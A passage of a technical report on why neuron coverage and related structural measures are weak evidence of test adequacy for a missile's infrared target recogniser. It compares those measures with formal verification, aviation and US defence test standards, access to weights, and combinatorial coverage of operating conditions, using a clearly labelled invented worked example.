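Suppose this rule is right except in one corner, where heat is above 0.8 and the match is below 0.2. An object there, such as a bonfire, should be classified as background, but the network always reports it as a target because the heat alone exceeds 0.8. The corner measures 0.2 by 0.2, so it contains 4% of all possible inputs.

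Ten tests could set heat and match to the same value, from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.1. The network correctly reports no target in the first four, where the two values sum to 0.7 or less, and a target in the other six, where they sum to 0.9 or more. Together the tests fill all ten sections of both neurons, so KMNC is 100%. With 100 sections per neuron, 100 tests along the same diagonal would also give 100% and still miss the corner.

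The engineers could easily produce such a suite by photographing only cold, empty fields and tanks with their engines running, since heat and match would then rise together in almost every image. By comparison, ten tests drawn uniformly at random would have about a one in three chance of hitting the corner.

Counting combinations of on and off neurons does not help either. Adding tests at (0, 0), (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5) produces all four combinations of the two neurons, and all three tests pass.

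A grid that combines the sections of both neurons would catch the fault, because every test with heat above 0.9 and a match below 0.1 fails. That grid has 10 × 10 = 100 cells, but it would have 1,000 for three neurons and 10²⁶⁸ for the 268 neurons of LeNet-5. Many of those cells would be impossible to reach, but nobody could list which ones.

### Faults of omission

Structural coverage can measure only the parts that a component has. *Faults of Omission* (Marick, 2000) discusses faults in which something is missing from the code, design or requirements.

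*Understanding Your Coverage Data* (Google Testing Blog, 2008) gives an example in which tests reach full coverage but miss a fault. A function can return success, a recoverable error or a fatal error. The calling code checks for a fatal error and treats everything else as success. Two tests, one for a fatal error and one for success, give 100% coverage. A test for the recoverable error would expose the fault, but it looks redundant because it adds no coverage.

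A neural network can lack a feature in the same way. Suppose the recogniser's training data included no ambulances, so none of its neurons responds to a red cross. No coverage criterion will list the missing neuron as uncovered. A photograph of an ambulance may activate only the neurons that lorries and tanks already activate, so it adds little or no coverage even if the recogniser labels it "tank". The two-input network also lacks a neuron. It would need one that responds to heat without a tank's outline to get the corner right, and coverage of the two existing neurons cannot show that this one is missing.

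Tests written from requirements are much better at finding omissions, as Hamlet and Taylor observe of "missing logic" faults. If a requirement says that the recogniser must not label marked ambulances as targets, someone has to photograph marked ambulances to test this. Neither kind of testing is likely to reveal omissions in the requirements themselves. Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, likewise lists missing requirements and insufficient data among the things that structural coverage of a neural network cannot detect.

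### Correct answers and likelihood of use

Coverage does not depend on whether the network's answers are right, and Zhu and colleagues note that this is true of test adequacy measures generally. If the one-input network's output were reversed, so that it reported a target only when h₁ + h₂ was 0.5 or less, all three tests would fail but every coverage figure would stay the same. A coverage figure is therefore useless without the test results, and someone must also have checked that the labels used to judge the answers are correct.

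Coverage also doesn't reflect how often each kind of input will occur. The one-input network fails on 20% of its range, but its failure rate in service depends on where in that range the inputs lie. It will hardly ever fail if nearly all inputs are close to zero, but it will usually fail if most are near 0.6. Coverage is 100% in both cases, so the failure rate can't be worked out from it.

Hamlet and Taylor consider random testing, with inputs drawn as they will occur in use, the only standard for reliability. They calculate that passing one test in each of 100 input classes gives high confidence only that a program fails less than about once in 25 uses.

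Activations can help estimate a failure rate if the images come from the operating domain. Li and colleagues consider engineers who have many field images but can label only a few. They divide the range of each neuron in the last hidden layer into equal sections, much as KMNC does. They then choose a sample in which the sections occur in about the same proportions as in the whole collection, rather than trying to hit every section once. In their experiments, this method needed about half as many labelled images as random sampling to estimate accuracy with the same precision.

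### The case for structural measures

*The Utility of Neural Network Test Coverage Measures* (Ashmore and Banks, 2021) is the most relevant defence of these measures. It compares them with the aims of coverage in conventional safety-related software. Ashmore and Banks are researchers at the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, and one of them helped to devise sign-sign coverage. As with the sign-sign paper, the Ministry of Defence sponsored the research, but the presentation does not represent the ministry's views or policy.

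They say testing should show both that the software satisfies its requirements and that the requirements cover everything the software does. They add that even for conventional software, full coverage and complete requirements-based testing do not guarantee error-free code. They list four conditions that make conventional coverage work and conclude that neural networks meet none of them.

| Condition for conventional software | Ashmore and Banks's assessment of neural networks |
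|---|---|
| The requirements are complete | Networks solve open problems, for which no complete and unambiguous set of requirements exists |
| Engineers can break the requirements down into smaller ones | Some breakdown may be possible, but not to a level from which anyone could write code |
| Behaviour is closely linked to structure | The link between activations and behaviour is indirect and poorly understood |
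| Coverage is efficient to measure | Highly optimised hardware may not give access to individual activations |

Most research papers pass over the last condition, which is a practical one. If the missile's onboard computer does not expose activations, the supplier will have to measure coverage on another machine, and the figure will describe the network as it ran there.

Ashmore and Banks nevertheless think that current techniques can partly meet both aims. To show that a network satisfies its requirements, they suggest disciplined specification, checks of robustness to adversarial examples, and training that builds in logical constraints. To show that the requirements cover the network's behaviour, they suggest searching for backdoors (hidden behaviour planted by an attacker) and testing four kinds of input: everything the network can receive, what it should receive in use, what it would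 receive if other equipment failed, and what an attacker might supply. Few of these techniques involve counting neurons, so they support a broad programme of testing better than they support a coverage figure.

Another of their suggestions does use neurons and partly supports the same-unit premise. *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes a search for decision patterns, which specify that certain neurons are on and certain others off. A pattern qualifies only if every input that matches it produces a stated output, such as the label "tank". The tool *Prophecy* (2025) finds such patterns by recording activations on many inputs and training a decision tree on them. Each path through the tree gives a pattern that could serve as a condition for the output.

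Once someone has proved that a pattern qualifies, all inputs that match it receive the same label. The supplier's argument also needs that label to be correct for every input in the class or wrong for every one. This requirement can fail, because a lorry that matches the pattern also gets the label "tank".

Ashmore and Banks also propose five uses for coverage measures that do not depend on the argument from full coverage. The evidence for them varies:

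- **Comparing training data with independent test data, as the network responds to them.** This has the best support, since Ren and colleagues found that coverage usually reflects a missing category.
- **Deciding whether more training data is worth collecting.** Coverage might reveal a gross gap for the same reason, but a high figure would not show that the data were sufficient.
- **Generating inputs to extend the training data.** This has little support, since Yang and colleagues found no significant benefit from choosing images that raise coverage.
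- **Choosing the better covered of two networks that perform equally well.** This is doubtful, because different criteria can rank the same networks in different orders.
- **Monitoring the network in service for unusual activations.** This is plausible, since networks tend to be less accurate on surprising inputs, but it would need its own tests for false alarms and missed failures.

Ashmore and Banks conclude that current coverage measures cannot provide the same confidence for neural networks as coverage does for traditional software, but are valuable in other ways. A supplier could fairly cite this conclusion to support using coverage during development, but not to claim that 100% coverage makes testing complete.

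### What formal verification can prove

Formal verification allows conclusions about inputs that nobody has tested. A program called a verifier uses mathematics to analyze every input in a region at once, rather than running examples. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), the verifier receives a network, a set of inputs, a property that the outputs should have, and a time limit. It may prove that the property holds for the whole set, find a counterexample, or fail to reach an answer.

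For example, suppose the property is that the one-input network reports no target for any x from −0.4 to 0.4. A simple verifier calculates the range of each neuron separately. Each can be anything from 0 to 0.4, so the verifier's upper bound on their sum is 0.8, which is above the limit of 0.5. The property is true, but the result is inconclusive because the calculation doesn't account for h₁ and h₂ never being large together.

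The verifier can then split the region at zero. From −0.4 to 0, h₁ is always 0 and h₂ is at most 0.4, so the sum cannot exceed 0.4. From 0 to 0.4, h₂ is always 0 and h₁ is at most 0.4, so the same limit holds. Together, these bounds prove the property for all of the infinitely many inputs in the region. The competition's winner, α,β-CROWN, combines more precise bounds with repeated splitting and runs on graphics processors.

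If the engineers instead ask whether the network reports no target for every x from −0.7 to 0.7, as required, the verifier can return the counterexample x = 0.6, which reveals the fault that tests with full sign-sign coverage missed.

The method has also found an unwanted behaviour in a more realistic network. Cofer describes how he and two colleagues used a verifier called Marabou on a Boeing network for avoiding collisions between aircraft. They found that the aircraft always turned away, as it should, from another flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away, but that it did not turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance.

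A coverage figure shows which internal units the tests exercised, but not how the network will answer other inputs. A proof does establish something about untested inputs, because it covers all the inputs in a stated region, whichever neurons those inputs activate. However, it establishes only the stated property. Engineers could prove that the two-input network always reports a target when heat and match both exceed 0.5, and the bonfire fault would remain because the proof doesn't cover the inputs that cause it.

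Stating the right property is especially hard for images. Engineers can write "less than 2,750 metres away" as a condition on an input, but no one has a formula for all the images that show a tank. Engineers usually use local robustness as the property instead, which means that the label stays the same when every pixel changes by no more than a small amount. Proving this for 5,000 photographs would cover only the images very close to each one, so it would leave out a tank under snow, which differs far more from a summer photograph. If the recogniser had mislabelled one of the photographs, the proof would show that it mislabels all the nearby images too.

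Size is another limit. In 2023, Cofer was willing to accept a neural network for the most critical aviation functions only if it had a small number of well-defined numerical inputs, which excludes images. The 2026 competition included image networks as large as VGG16, but Ladner and colleagues still describe verification as an open problem.

A proof may also not hold exactly on the onboard computer. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results, so an answer very close to the limit can differ between machines. In earlier competitions, the organisers accepted counterexamples that violated the conditions by a tiny margin, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. In 2026 they required the input to satisfy its conditions exactly and ran the network on a fixed version of the software. Verifiers can also give wrong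 results, and the organisers deduct 150 points for an incorrect result and award 10 for a correct one.

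## Checking what civil standards and defence test rules accept as evidence

Full coverage does not show that testing is complete, so a supplier may instead cite a standard that mentions neuron coverage (NC). One ISO/IEC report lists NC and several related measures but does not require a particular score. Aviation regulators and the US Department of Defense mainly ask for good data and good performance in the conditions where the component will be used.

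Some official documents do not mention neuron coverage, so they neither accept nor reject it. A supplier can still offer a coverage figure as extra evidence, but cannot claim that these documents accept the measure.

### ISO/IEC documents on testing AI

ISO/IEC's *Software and systems engineering — Software testing — Part 11* (2020), also called TR 29119-11, introduces the testing of AI systems, mainly for testers who are new to them. Its chapter on white-box testing, which uses knowledge of a component's internal parts, lists six coverage measures for neural networks: neuron, threshold, sign change, value change, sign-sign and layer coverage. It covers the measures, their effectiveness and the available tools in only about two pages.

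The report lists threshold coverage separately from neuron coverage, whereas Pei and colleagues included the threshold in their definition of neuron coverage. A supplier who cites the report should therefore define the coverage measure as well as name it.

The document is a Technical Report, which gives information such as the state of the art and sets no requirements, so reaching 95% coverage can't make anyone compliant with it. Anyone who cites its list of measures should also cite its clause on their effectiveness. But ISO/IEC published the report in November 2020, before the experiments by Aghababaeyan and colleagues and by Ren and colleagues, so the later evidence should carry more weight.

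ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025), is a Technical Specification, which can set requirements. The requirements it takes from other standards concern test processes and documentation. It associates structure-based techniques with unit testing, where they apply to the code "rather than the model as a whole". For the trained model, it adds data quality testing, which examines the data used to build the model, and model testing, which checks whether the model performs acceptably in its intended use.

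The specification defines 46 terms, including "neuron", but none is a coverage measure. Clause 7.4.4 does deal with specialist coverage measures. If a supplier cites that clause in support of NC, the buyer should ask for the exact wording and check whether it requires the measure, recommends it or only describes it.

Under this specification, testers identify the risks and then choose tests to address them, so a buyer can ask which risk a coverage figure addresses. An NC figure would not address the risk that the recogniser labels ambulances as tanks, for example, because engineers could raise NC without using any pictures of ambulances.

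### EASA's learning assurance objectives

Civil aviation rules show what cautious regulators consider good evidence, although they do not bind missile makers. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sets out its expectations in its *Concept Paper*, which is guidance for companies seeking approval. The paper's central idea is learning assurance, a planned process for finding and correcting errors in how a component learns from data. The process should give adequate confidence that the component meets its requirements and copes with new or slightly altered inputs.

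Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the main objectives:

| Objective | What the applicant has to do |
|---|---|
| DM-07 and DM-08 | Define the required data quality, including completeness and correct labels, and verify that the data meet it |
| LM-02 and LM-05 | Choose performance measures and test the model against them on independent data that reflect operating conditions |
| LM-03 | Identify the hardware and software used for training, and qualify them if the safety argument relies on them |
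| LM-04 | Give numerical limits on how well the model's performance carries over to new inputs |
| LM-06 | Document any conversion of the model for the onboard computer and show that it does not make the model worse |

None of these objectives, as they describe them, asks for neuron coverage.

Objective LM-04 goes furthest beyond what a coverage figure can offer. Applicants typically meet it with a mixture of extensive testing and theory. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, gives a simple example of such a limit:

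true failure rate ≤ measured failure rate + √(ln(1/δ) / (2n))

where n is the number of test images and δ is the accepted chance that the limit is wrong. Suppose the recogniser makes 150 mistakes on 5,000 images, a failure rate of 3%. With δ at 5%, the second term is 1.7%, so engineers can be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than 4.7%.

The calculation is valid only if the images are an independent random sample of those the recogniser will process in use. Five thousand video frames of the same three tanks would not be such a sample. The formula does not include neuron coverage, and adding altered images to raise coverage would make the sample less representative.

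EASA will also at first accept only components that are trained on labelled data and frozen before use, and it excludes those at the two most critical levels, A and B. A learned component cannot get a lower level just because it is a small part of a larger system.

These rules are still changing. EASA has proposed detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness in response to the EU's AI Act. *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* (Unmanned Airspace) reported that the agency planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply them to particular areas of aviation. In a September 2026 conference paper, EASA (2026) still described the next issue of its guidance as proposed. That month, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the agency was moving toward requirements for specific domains. A supplier who claims to follow EASA's guidance should therefore say which issue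 it follows.

### What the FAA wants to know about a trained model

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has focused on individual projects instead of writing general guidance first. In meetings with industry, it described six properties that determine whether a trained model can reliably meet its requirements. The table is based on Bezzecchi and colleagues' account, with examples added for the recogniser.

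| Property | Meaning | Example for the recogniser |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely outputs agree with the expected outputs | Share of test images labelled correctly |
| Behaviour | What the model does inside and outside its operating domain | Its answers for tanks and lorries, and for a ship it was never meant to see |
| Expected error | A statistical measure of error in use | Predicted failure rate on new images |
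| Level of confidence | A statistical assessment of how good the output is | How far engineers can rely on a "tank" label |
| Sensitivity | How much the output changes when the input changes | Effect of slight blur on the scores |
| Data completeness | Whether the data cover all valid inputs | Images of each target in every season and at every time of day |

The FAA expects applicants to turn these properties into requirements for their own system and then show that the deployed system meets them. Data completeness is the closest of the six to a coverage measure, but it concerns inputs rather than neurons. A supplier could report NC as background, but it would not establish any of these properties.

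Collins Aerospace has already taken a small neural network through this process. The network recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. Collins submitted a description of the network's design and operating domain, details of its training data and training process, and test results showing that it met its requirements. The FAA then approved a way for the network to comply with existing rules.

Bezzecchi and colleagues do not mention structural coverage in their summary of that evidence. But this was a level D function, for which DO-178C requires no structural coverage, so the case does not show what the FAA would accept in its place for a more critical function.

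### The unfinished joint standard

EUROCAE in Europe and SAE International in the US are writing a joint aviation standard for machine learning, which EUROCAE calls ED-324 and SAE calls ARP6983. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA in August 2025, describes the seventh draft. The committee was then working through about 1,800 comments from SAE's first ballot and hoped to publish the standard in June 2026.

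Publication of ED-324 was delayed. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists the standard as under development, and in late October 2026 EUROCAE's *WG-114* web page still showed it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December. A supplier who claimed compliance at that point could only have meant compliance with a draft.

The first edition will cover models that learn from labelled data and do not change in service, so the recogniser's training method would qualify. But the recogniser is probably too safety-critical for the standard, which developers cannot use if their safety assessment gives a level above C. Mistaking an ambulance for a tank could kill people, which would probably put the recogniser at level A or B on the civil scale.

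Neither the presentation nor Bezzecchi and colleagues' account of the draft lists structural coverage of the trained model as an objective. Both are summaries, so the full text may contain more. They describe a performance-based approach in which developers set requirements for the model and its data, then verify the datasets, data processing and trained model against them.

Developers then build the model into software or hardware under the existing standards. Structural coverage still applies to that code, although at level C a single image might achieve it for the routines that run the network. Developers also have to check that the installed model performs as well as the trained one, which they can do only after integrating it into the larger system.

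### The US manual for operational testing

The most relevant document for a missile is the US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which sets rules for testing military systems that use AI. It covers operational testing, which checks whether a system works for its users in realistic conditions, and live fire testing, which examines survivability and lethality. The manual concentrates on supervised learning, the method used to train the recogniser, and excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI. The department plans to update the manual as test procedures for those methods mature, so a buyer should check for a newer version before quoting it in a contract.

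The manual does not mention neuron or structural coverage. The word "coverage" appears only once, where the manual requires test plans to explain how the training and validation data relate to the test data. One example it gives is how well the data cover the expected operating conditions.

Test organisations must define their own criteria for adequate testing. The manual suggests two kinds of measure but allows others:

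- **Diversity of the test data.** This is how similar or different the test data are to the training data. The manual does not say how different they should be. Test images almost identical to the training images would reveal little, but images with nothing in common with them might not represent real use. The separate dataset for independent testing has to include both familiar and new kinds of example.
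- **Combinations of features.** Testers compare the combinations present in the data with those in the operating environment. For example, tanks, lorries and ambulances on grass, sand and snow make nine combinations. A test set could include every vehicle and every kind of ground but only three of the nine, with no tank on snow.

A supplier could argue that surprise adequacy satisfies the first suggestion, since it measures how far an input's activations lie from those of the training data. The manual does not rule this out, but the test organisation would have to decide whether distance between activations reflects differences that matter in the field. NC would be harder to justify, because it does not compare the test data with either the training data or the operating environment.

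Besides adequate data, the manual requires the test organisation to define the whole range of operating conditions and explain how the system performs across it. The test strategy must include measures such as accuracy, precision and recall. Precision is the share of the recogniser's "tank" labels that are correct, and recall is the share of real tanks that it labels as tanks.

Suppose a test contains 200 tanks. The recogniser correctly labels 190 of them as tanks, but also wrongly labels 60 other objects as tanks. Recall is 95% (190/200), but precision is 76% (190/250), so almost one "tank" label in four is wrong. The FAA uses "precision" more broadly to mean agreement with the expected output, so a supplier who reports precision should say which definition applies.

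Testers must also evaluate the recogniser as part of the complete weapon, together with the people who operate it, not just on its own. They must also consider whether compressing or converting the network for the onboard computer has changed its behaviour.

### The two US guidebooks

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (February 2025) offers guidance to government teams that test systems during development, before operational testing begins. It states that traditional comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, partly because small changes in input can alter the output and because models have so many parameters. These problems make it hard to generalise from particular tests. A supplier who claimed that 100% neuron coverage made testing complete would therefore contradict the guidebook's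 premise.

Its responses include involving testers early, writing testable requirements, and using formal methods to supplement physical tests. In practice, testing is adequate when it produces evidence that supports a particular engineering or purchasing decision.

In September, the Department of Defense published a second guide, the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025). It covers systems that act physically without continuous human control, so it would apply to a missile that chooses its own target. It is explicitly not a directive. It warns that opaque AI components can perform in unknown ways in untested scenarios, and recommends testing a system repeatedly as it is developed, starting from the missions it has to carry out.

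The autonomy guidebook has a section on the challenges of "test adequacy and coverage". The heading alone does not support NC, because "coverage" can refer to missions and operating conditions or to neurons. If a supplier cites the section, the buyer should check which meaning applies.

These American documents do not bind the UK Ministry of Defence's suppliers. The ministry has its own rules for AI in JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, and a supplier should agree with the ministry what test evidence those rules call for.

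### Getting access to weights and activations

Calculating any of the neuron-based measures requires recording activations. A government tester may be unable to do this because the supplier may treat the network's weights as a trade secret. Even if the supplier cooperates, the tester may be unable to read activations from the missile's computer, as Ashmore and Banks warn.

The Department of Defense manual partly addresses the problem. The program manager must give the test team the relevant datasets and trained models, along with the rights to use them. Test organisations must also work with the program manager on contract terms for access, including to the network's architecture and trained parameters. The stated purpose is to check the developer's performance results, and the manual does not mention activations. But a tester who has the architecture, the trained parameters and the routines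 that prepare each image can run the network and record its activations.

These duties fall on government officials, whereas the supplier has to provide only what the contract says. If the contract omits the weights, the tester may receive nothing but the finished weapon. The amount of access determines which figures the tester can calculate:

| What the tester receives | What the tester can calculate | What the tester still cannot check |
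|---|---|---|
| The finished weapon | Accuracy, precision and recall | Any neuron-based figure |
| The supplier's record of activations | NC and top-k neuron coverage for the supplier's tests | Whether the record came from the delivered network |
| The architecture, weights and image-preparation routines | NC, top-k and sign-sign coverage for any test images | Measures that depend on the training data |
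| All of these and the training data | Also k-multisection neuron coverage, boundary coverage and surprise coverage | Whether activations are the same on the missile's computer |

Access matters most for the government's independent test dataset. Under the manual, testers must not share these images with the developer, and none of them may appear in the developer's own datasets. The developer cannot calculate coverage for images it doesn't have, so any coverage figure it reports describes its own tests. Only a tester who can run the network and record its activations can measure whether the independent tests cover more or less.

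A supplier who refuses to release the weights could offer a sealed program for the tester to run on a government computer. To measure NC, the program would need to report only each neuron's highest activation. The tester would have to trust that the program contained the same network as the missile, but could partly check this by comparing the labels that the two give to the same images.

The weights are worth negotiating for because formal verification and gradient attacks need them. The manual also requires live fire testing to include deliberate attempts to deceive the AI, which testers can design more effectively with the weights. Neuron coverage is a poor reason to negotiate for the weights, but a contract that secures access for these other purposes would also let the tester calculate it with little extra work.

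## Reporting coverage for a weapon component and the evidence to put beside it

A coverage figure can be useful in a weapon's test report if the report gives enough detail for someone else to recalculate it and claims only what the figure can support. The report also needs evidence about which conditions the tests included and how often the component fails in them.

### A worked report for an infrared recogniser

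The recogniser in this example is invented, and so are all the figures about it. It labels objects in a missile's infrared images as tank, lorry or background. The supplier tested it on 3,000 images and reports 92% neuron coverage (NC). An evaluation team has the network's weights and 20,000 field images, meaning infrared images from the operating domain that the supplier has never had. The team works through six steps:

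1. State the claim that the figure is meant to support.
2. Identify the exact model.
3. Name the criterion and all its settings.
4. Compare the figure with those of random suites of the same size.
5. List the uncovered neurons and try to explain them.
6. Check whether coverage is related to known faults on this model.

The claim that testing was thorough is too broad for step 1, so the team makes the narrower claim that the supplier's images exercise the neurons about as widely as field images do. The team can use coverage to find out whether this is false.

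The table shows what the team records for steps 2 and 3.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Version 4.2, with a checksum of the weights file |
| Computer | Evaluation computer, 32-bit arithmetic; the missile uses 8-bit |
| Neurons counted | 2,000 in the hidden layers; each feature map counts once, at its maximum |
| Rule | Activation above 0.5 on at least one test, without scaling |
| Tests | 3,000 unaltered images, with a list of files |
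| Result | 1,840 neurons covered (92.0%) |
| Other thresholds | 97.1% at 0.25; 70.4% at 0.75 |

A checksum is a short code calculated from a file, and the code changes if anyone alters the file. Without one, "version 4.2" could refer to two different sets of weights.

Software can record much of this automatically. *ADEPT* (Kao, Burnham and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that calculates NC, surprise adequacy and several other measures, and saves each score with its important settings. For measures that need a training range, these include the fraction of the training data used to set it. The tool uses default values if the user supplies no settings file, so a supplier could report a score without having chosen its settings. The tool can also reuse stored training ranges to save time. Suppliers should therefore confirm in the report that any stored ranges came from the model under test,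 not an earlier version.

For step 4, the team draws 200 random suites of 3,000 field images and calculates NC for each. The middle 95% of the results lie between 93.2% and 94.1%. Almost any random selection of field images scores higher than the supplier's 92.0%, so the claim is false.

Step 5 shows why. The team runs all the field and training images through the network and sorts the 160 uncovered neurons by what activates them:

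| What takes the neuron above 0.5 | Neurons | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Some field images | 52 | 41 respond mostly to vehicles in rain; the other 11 show no pattern |
| Only training images | 30 | Respond to artificially noisy copies made for training |
| No available image | 78 | Unknown; perhaps no realistic input activates them |

The supplier's suite has no images taken in rain. To fill this gap, and not to raise NC, the team replaces 300 near-identical summer images with 300 rain images. NC rises to 93.9%, which is within the random range. More importantly, the recogniser mislabels 31 of the new images.

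Only step 6 requires labels for the field images. The recogniser gets 400 of the 20,000 wrong, and the team groups these failures into 40 estimated faults. Across the 200 random suites, the rank correlation between NC and the number of faults found is 0.08. Chance alone would usually produce a value between −0.14 and 0.14, so the team has no evidence that coverage predicts faults on this model.

### Predicting faults from a score

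Evaluators have to repeat step 6 for each network because the relation between a score and faults can differ greatly between networks. *TEASMA* (Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and colleagues, 2023) uses subsets of a network's training data to fit a curve that relates a score to the share of faults found, then uses the curve to predict how many faults a new, unlabelled test suite will reveal. Most of the curves were far from straight, and their shapes varied widely across seven networks and six image collections.

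The study left out neuron coverage (NC) because of its poor results in earlier studies. For the distance-based version of surprise coverage, the predicted and actual shares agreed closely (R² of at least 0.90, where 1 is perfect), and the typical error was 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1. Mutation score, the share of deliberately altered copies of the network that a test suite detects, did better, with an average error of 0.09.

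Aghababaeyan and colleagues compared test suites of equal size and got results much less favourable to surprise coverage than these, so an evaluator who tries the method should also keep suite size fixed. The predictions apply only to inputs like the training data, so they might not have worked for a recogniser whose training data lacked rain.

A mutation score needs as much detail as a coverage figure, because it depends on the formula used. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues give an example in which four images detect both altered networks, for a score of 100%. Another published formula counts the classes of image that each altered network gets wrong, and it gives the same four images a score of 25%.

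### A bad sentence and its repair

The supplier's report contains this sentence:

> The recogniser achieved 92% neuron coverage, which demonstrates that testing was thorough.

It leaves out the model, the threshold and the tests, and its conclusion does not follow. The evaluation team replaces it with this:

> The supplier's 3,000 test images raised 1,840 of the 2,000 hidden neurons (92.0%) in model 4.2 above an activation of 0.5. Random suites of 3,000 field images usually covered 93.2% to 94.1%. This difference led us to discover that the supplier had not tested in rain. The recogniser then mislabelled 31 of 300 images taken in rain. We found no relation between coverage and the number of faults a suite reveals on this model, and we do not use coverage to estimate the failure rate.

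The new version is longer, but a reader can check every part of it. It also reports the failures in rain, which are the most useful result of the exercise.

### Comparing data and model versions

The comparison in step 5 works for any two sets of images. *Test & Evaluation Best Practices for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (Chandrasekaran, Cody and colleagues, 2023) criticises existing measures because they compare test data with training data but do not account for the environment where the component will operate. Using field images addresses part of this criticism. The team can count the neurons that field images activate but test images do not, then repeat the count whenever new field images arrive. If the count jumps in winter, the team should examine the winter images.

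A small difference is less informative, because a tank under snow may activate only neurons that the test images already covered. The earlier example of a natural failure showed this.

Coverage can also reveal that retraining has changed a network. Suppose the supplier retrains the recogniser and NC on the same 3,000 images falls from 92% to 81%. The fall shows that the network has changed, but not whether it got better or worse. Engineers have a reason to investigate, since one layer may have become almost inactive. They should also compare the labels that the old and new versions give to the field images. This is a more direct check and, like coverage, does not require knowing the correct labels.

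This works only for versions with the same design. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, by Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl, gives the example of two networks that use different functions in their neurons. The sigmoid function always produces a number above zero, so a single input gives nearly 100% coverage at a threshold of zero. The tanh function also produces negative numbers, so coverage is much lower, even if the two networks are equally good.

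### Counting combinations of conditions

Evaluators can also measure the inputs directly. *Assured Autonomy through Combinatorial Methods* (Kuhn, 2023), a presentation from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recommends this instead of neuron coverage, which it calls an indirect measure. NIST's project page *Combinatorial Testing for AI-Enabled Systems CT4AIES* describes structural and statistical coverage measures as relevant but "terribly inadequate" for many problems in assuring autonomous systems.

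Combinatorial coverage is the share of possible combinations of conditions that appear in a set of data:

combinatorial coverage = (combinations of t conditions present in the data) / (all valid combinations of t conditions)

Suppose that the recogniser's requirements name four conditions with two values each, and that the test suite has four images:

| Test image | Weather | Range | Background | Vehicle |
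|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | clear | near | grass | tank |
| 2 | clear | far | grass | lorry |
| 3 | rain | near | sand | lorry |
| 4 | clear | far | sand | tank |

Four conditions make six pairs, such as weather and range, and each pair has four combinations of values, for a total of 24 combinations. The images include 21 of them, so coverage is 87.5%. The three missing combinations are rain at far range, rain on grass, and a tank in rain. A fifth image, of a distant tank on grass in rain, would supply all three and raise coverage to 100%.

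Five images are enough to cover all the pairs, though they cover only five of the 16 full combinations. The justification for testing only pairs comes from conventional software. Kuhn reports that in 15 years of medical device recalls, a single factor caused 65% of the software faults, and one or two factors caused 96%. Across several kinds of software, no known failure required more than six factors.

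Kuhn leaves open whether the same is true of autonomous systems. If the recogniser failed only on tanks on sand in the rain, the five images would miss the fault, because they include each pair of these conditions but never all three together. The images cover only 20 of the 32 three-way combinations (62.5%), so measuring three-way coverage as well would reveal the gap.

### Comparing combinations in two sets of data

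Set difference coverage is the share of combinations in one dataset that are missing from another:

set difference = (combinations in the field data but not in the test data) / (combinations in the field data)

If the field images contain all 24 pairs and the test suite is the original four images, the set difference is 3/24, or 12.5%. Evaluators can compare field data with training data in the same way.

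Kuhn describes a case in which missing pairs of conditions may explain a surprising result. Researchers trained one network to detect aircraft in 21,151 satellite images of Southern California and another on 10,849 images of Northern California. The southern network did worse in the north despite its larger training set, but the northern network did not do worse in the south. The southern images lacked 12% of the pairs of conditions found in the northern images, while the northern images lacked only 2% of those found in the southern images. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on only two regions, and Kuhn says the link with accuracy needs much more study.

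Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, tested the idea by training a network on upright MNIST images of handwritten digits and testing it on rotated ones. They described each image by four conditions: the digit, whether it contains a closed loop, how dark the image is, and its region on a map produced by another neural network. An image counted as covered if every pair of its conditions had appeared in the training data.

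| Rotation | Accuracy on covered images | Accuracy on uncovered images |
|---|---|---|
| 15° | 96% | 81% |
| 30° | 76% | 51% |
| 45° | 49% | 18% |
| 60° | 31% | 10% |

The uncovered images were much harder for the network at every angle, so this kind of coverage can help evaluators find difficult tests. But at 45° the network also got more than half of the covered images wrong.

The totals for whole datasets were less useful. At both 15° and 75°, 7% of the pairs in the rotated images were missing from the training data, but accuracy was 95% at 15° and 20% at 75°. Accuracy instead tracked the share of training pairs missing from the rotated images. In the California case, the pairs that seemed to matter were those in the new data that were missing from the training data, so neither measure is a dependable predictor.

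Cody and colleagues present their results as refuting Li and colleagues, who found that structural coverage was not correlated with failures on natural inputs. Cody and colleagues argue that measuring the data is equivalent to measuring a network's input layer. But Li and colleagues criticised coverage of neurons inside the network, which this experiment did not measure.

### Choosing and recording the conditions

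Combinatorial coverage depends on which conditions people choose to record. In early experiments, Cody and colleagues found no correlation between coverage and error when they left out the map region, because rotation barely affects the loop and darkness conditions. For the infrared recogniser, a similar mistake would be to record the weather but not whether the vehicle's engine was hot.

*Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition* (Lanus and Freeman, 2025) describes a way to find out which conditions affect a network's performance. Engineers leave one combination of conditions out of the training data, retrain the network, and see whether it does worse on images with that combination. For aircraft in satellite images, resolution, type of landscape and time of day affected both precision and recall. Season affected only recall, and the maximum camera angle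 affected neither. The method takes a lot of computation because each combination requires training a new network.

Collecting such records for infrared images is feasible. *A Comprehensive Survey on Synthetic Infrared Image synthesis* (2024) describes a US Army database of 600,000 visible and infrared images that include military and civilian vehicles at different distances and angles. The database also contains weather data and the temperature differences of the targets.

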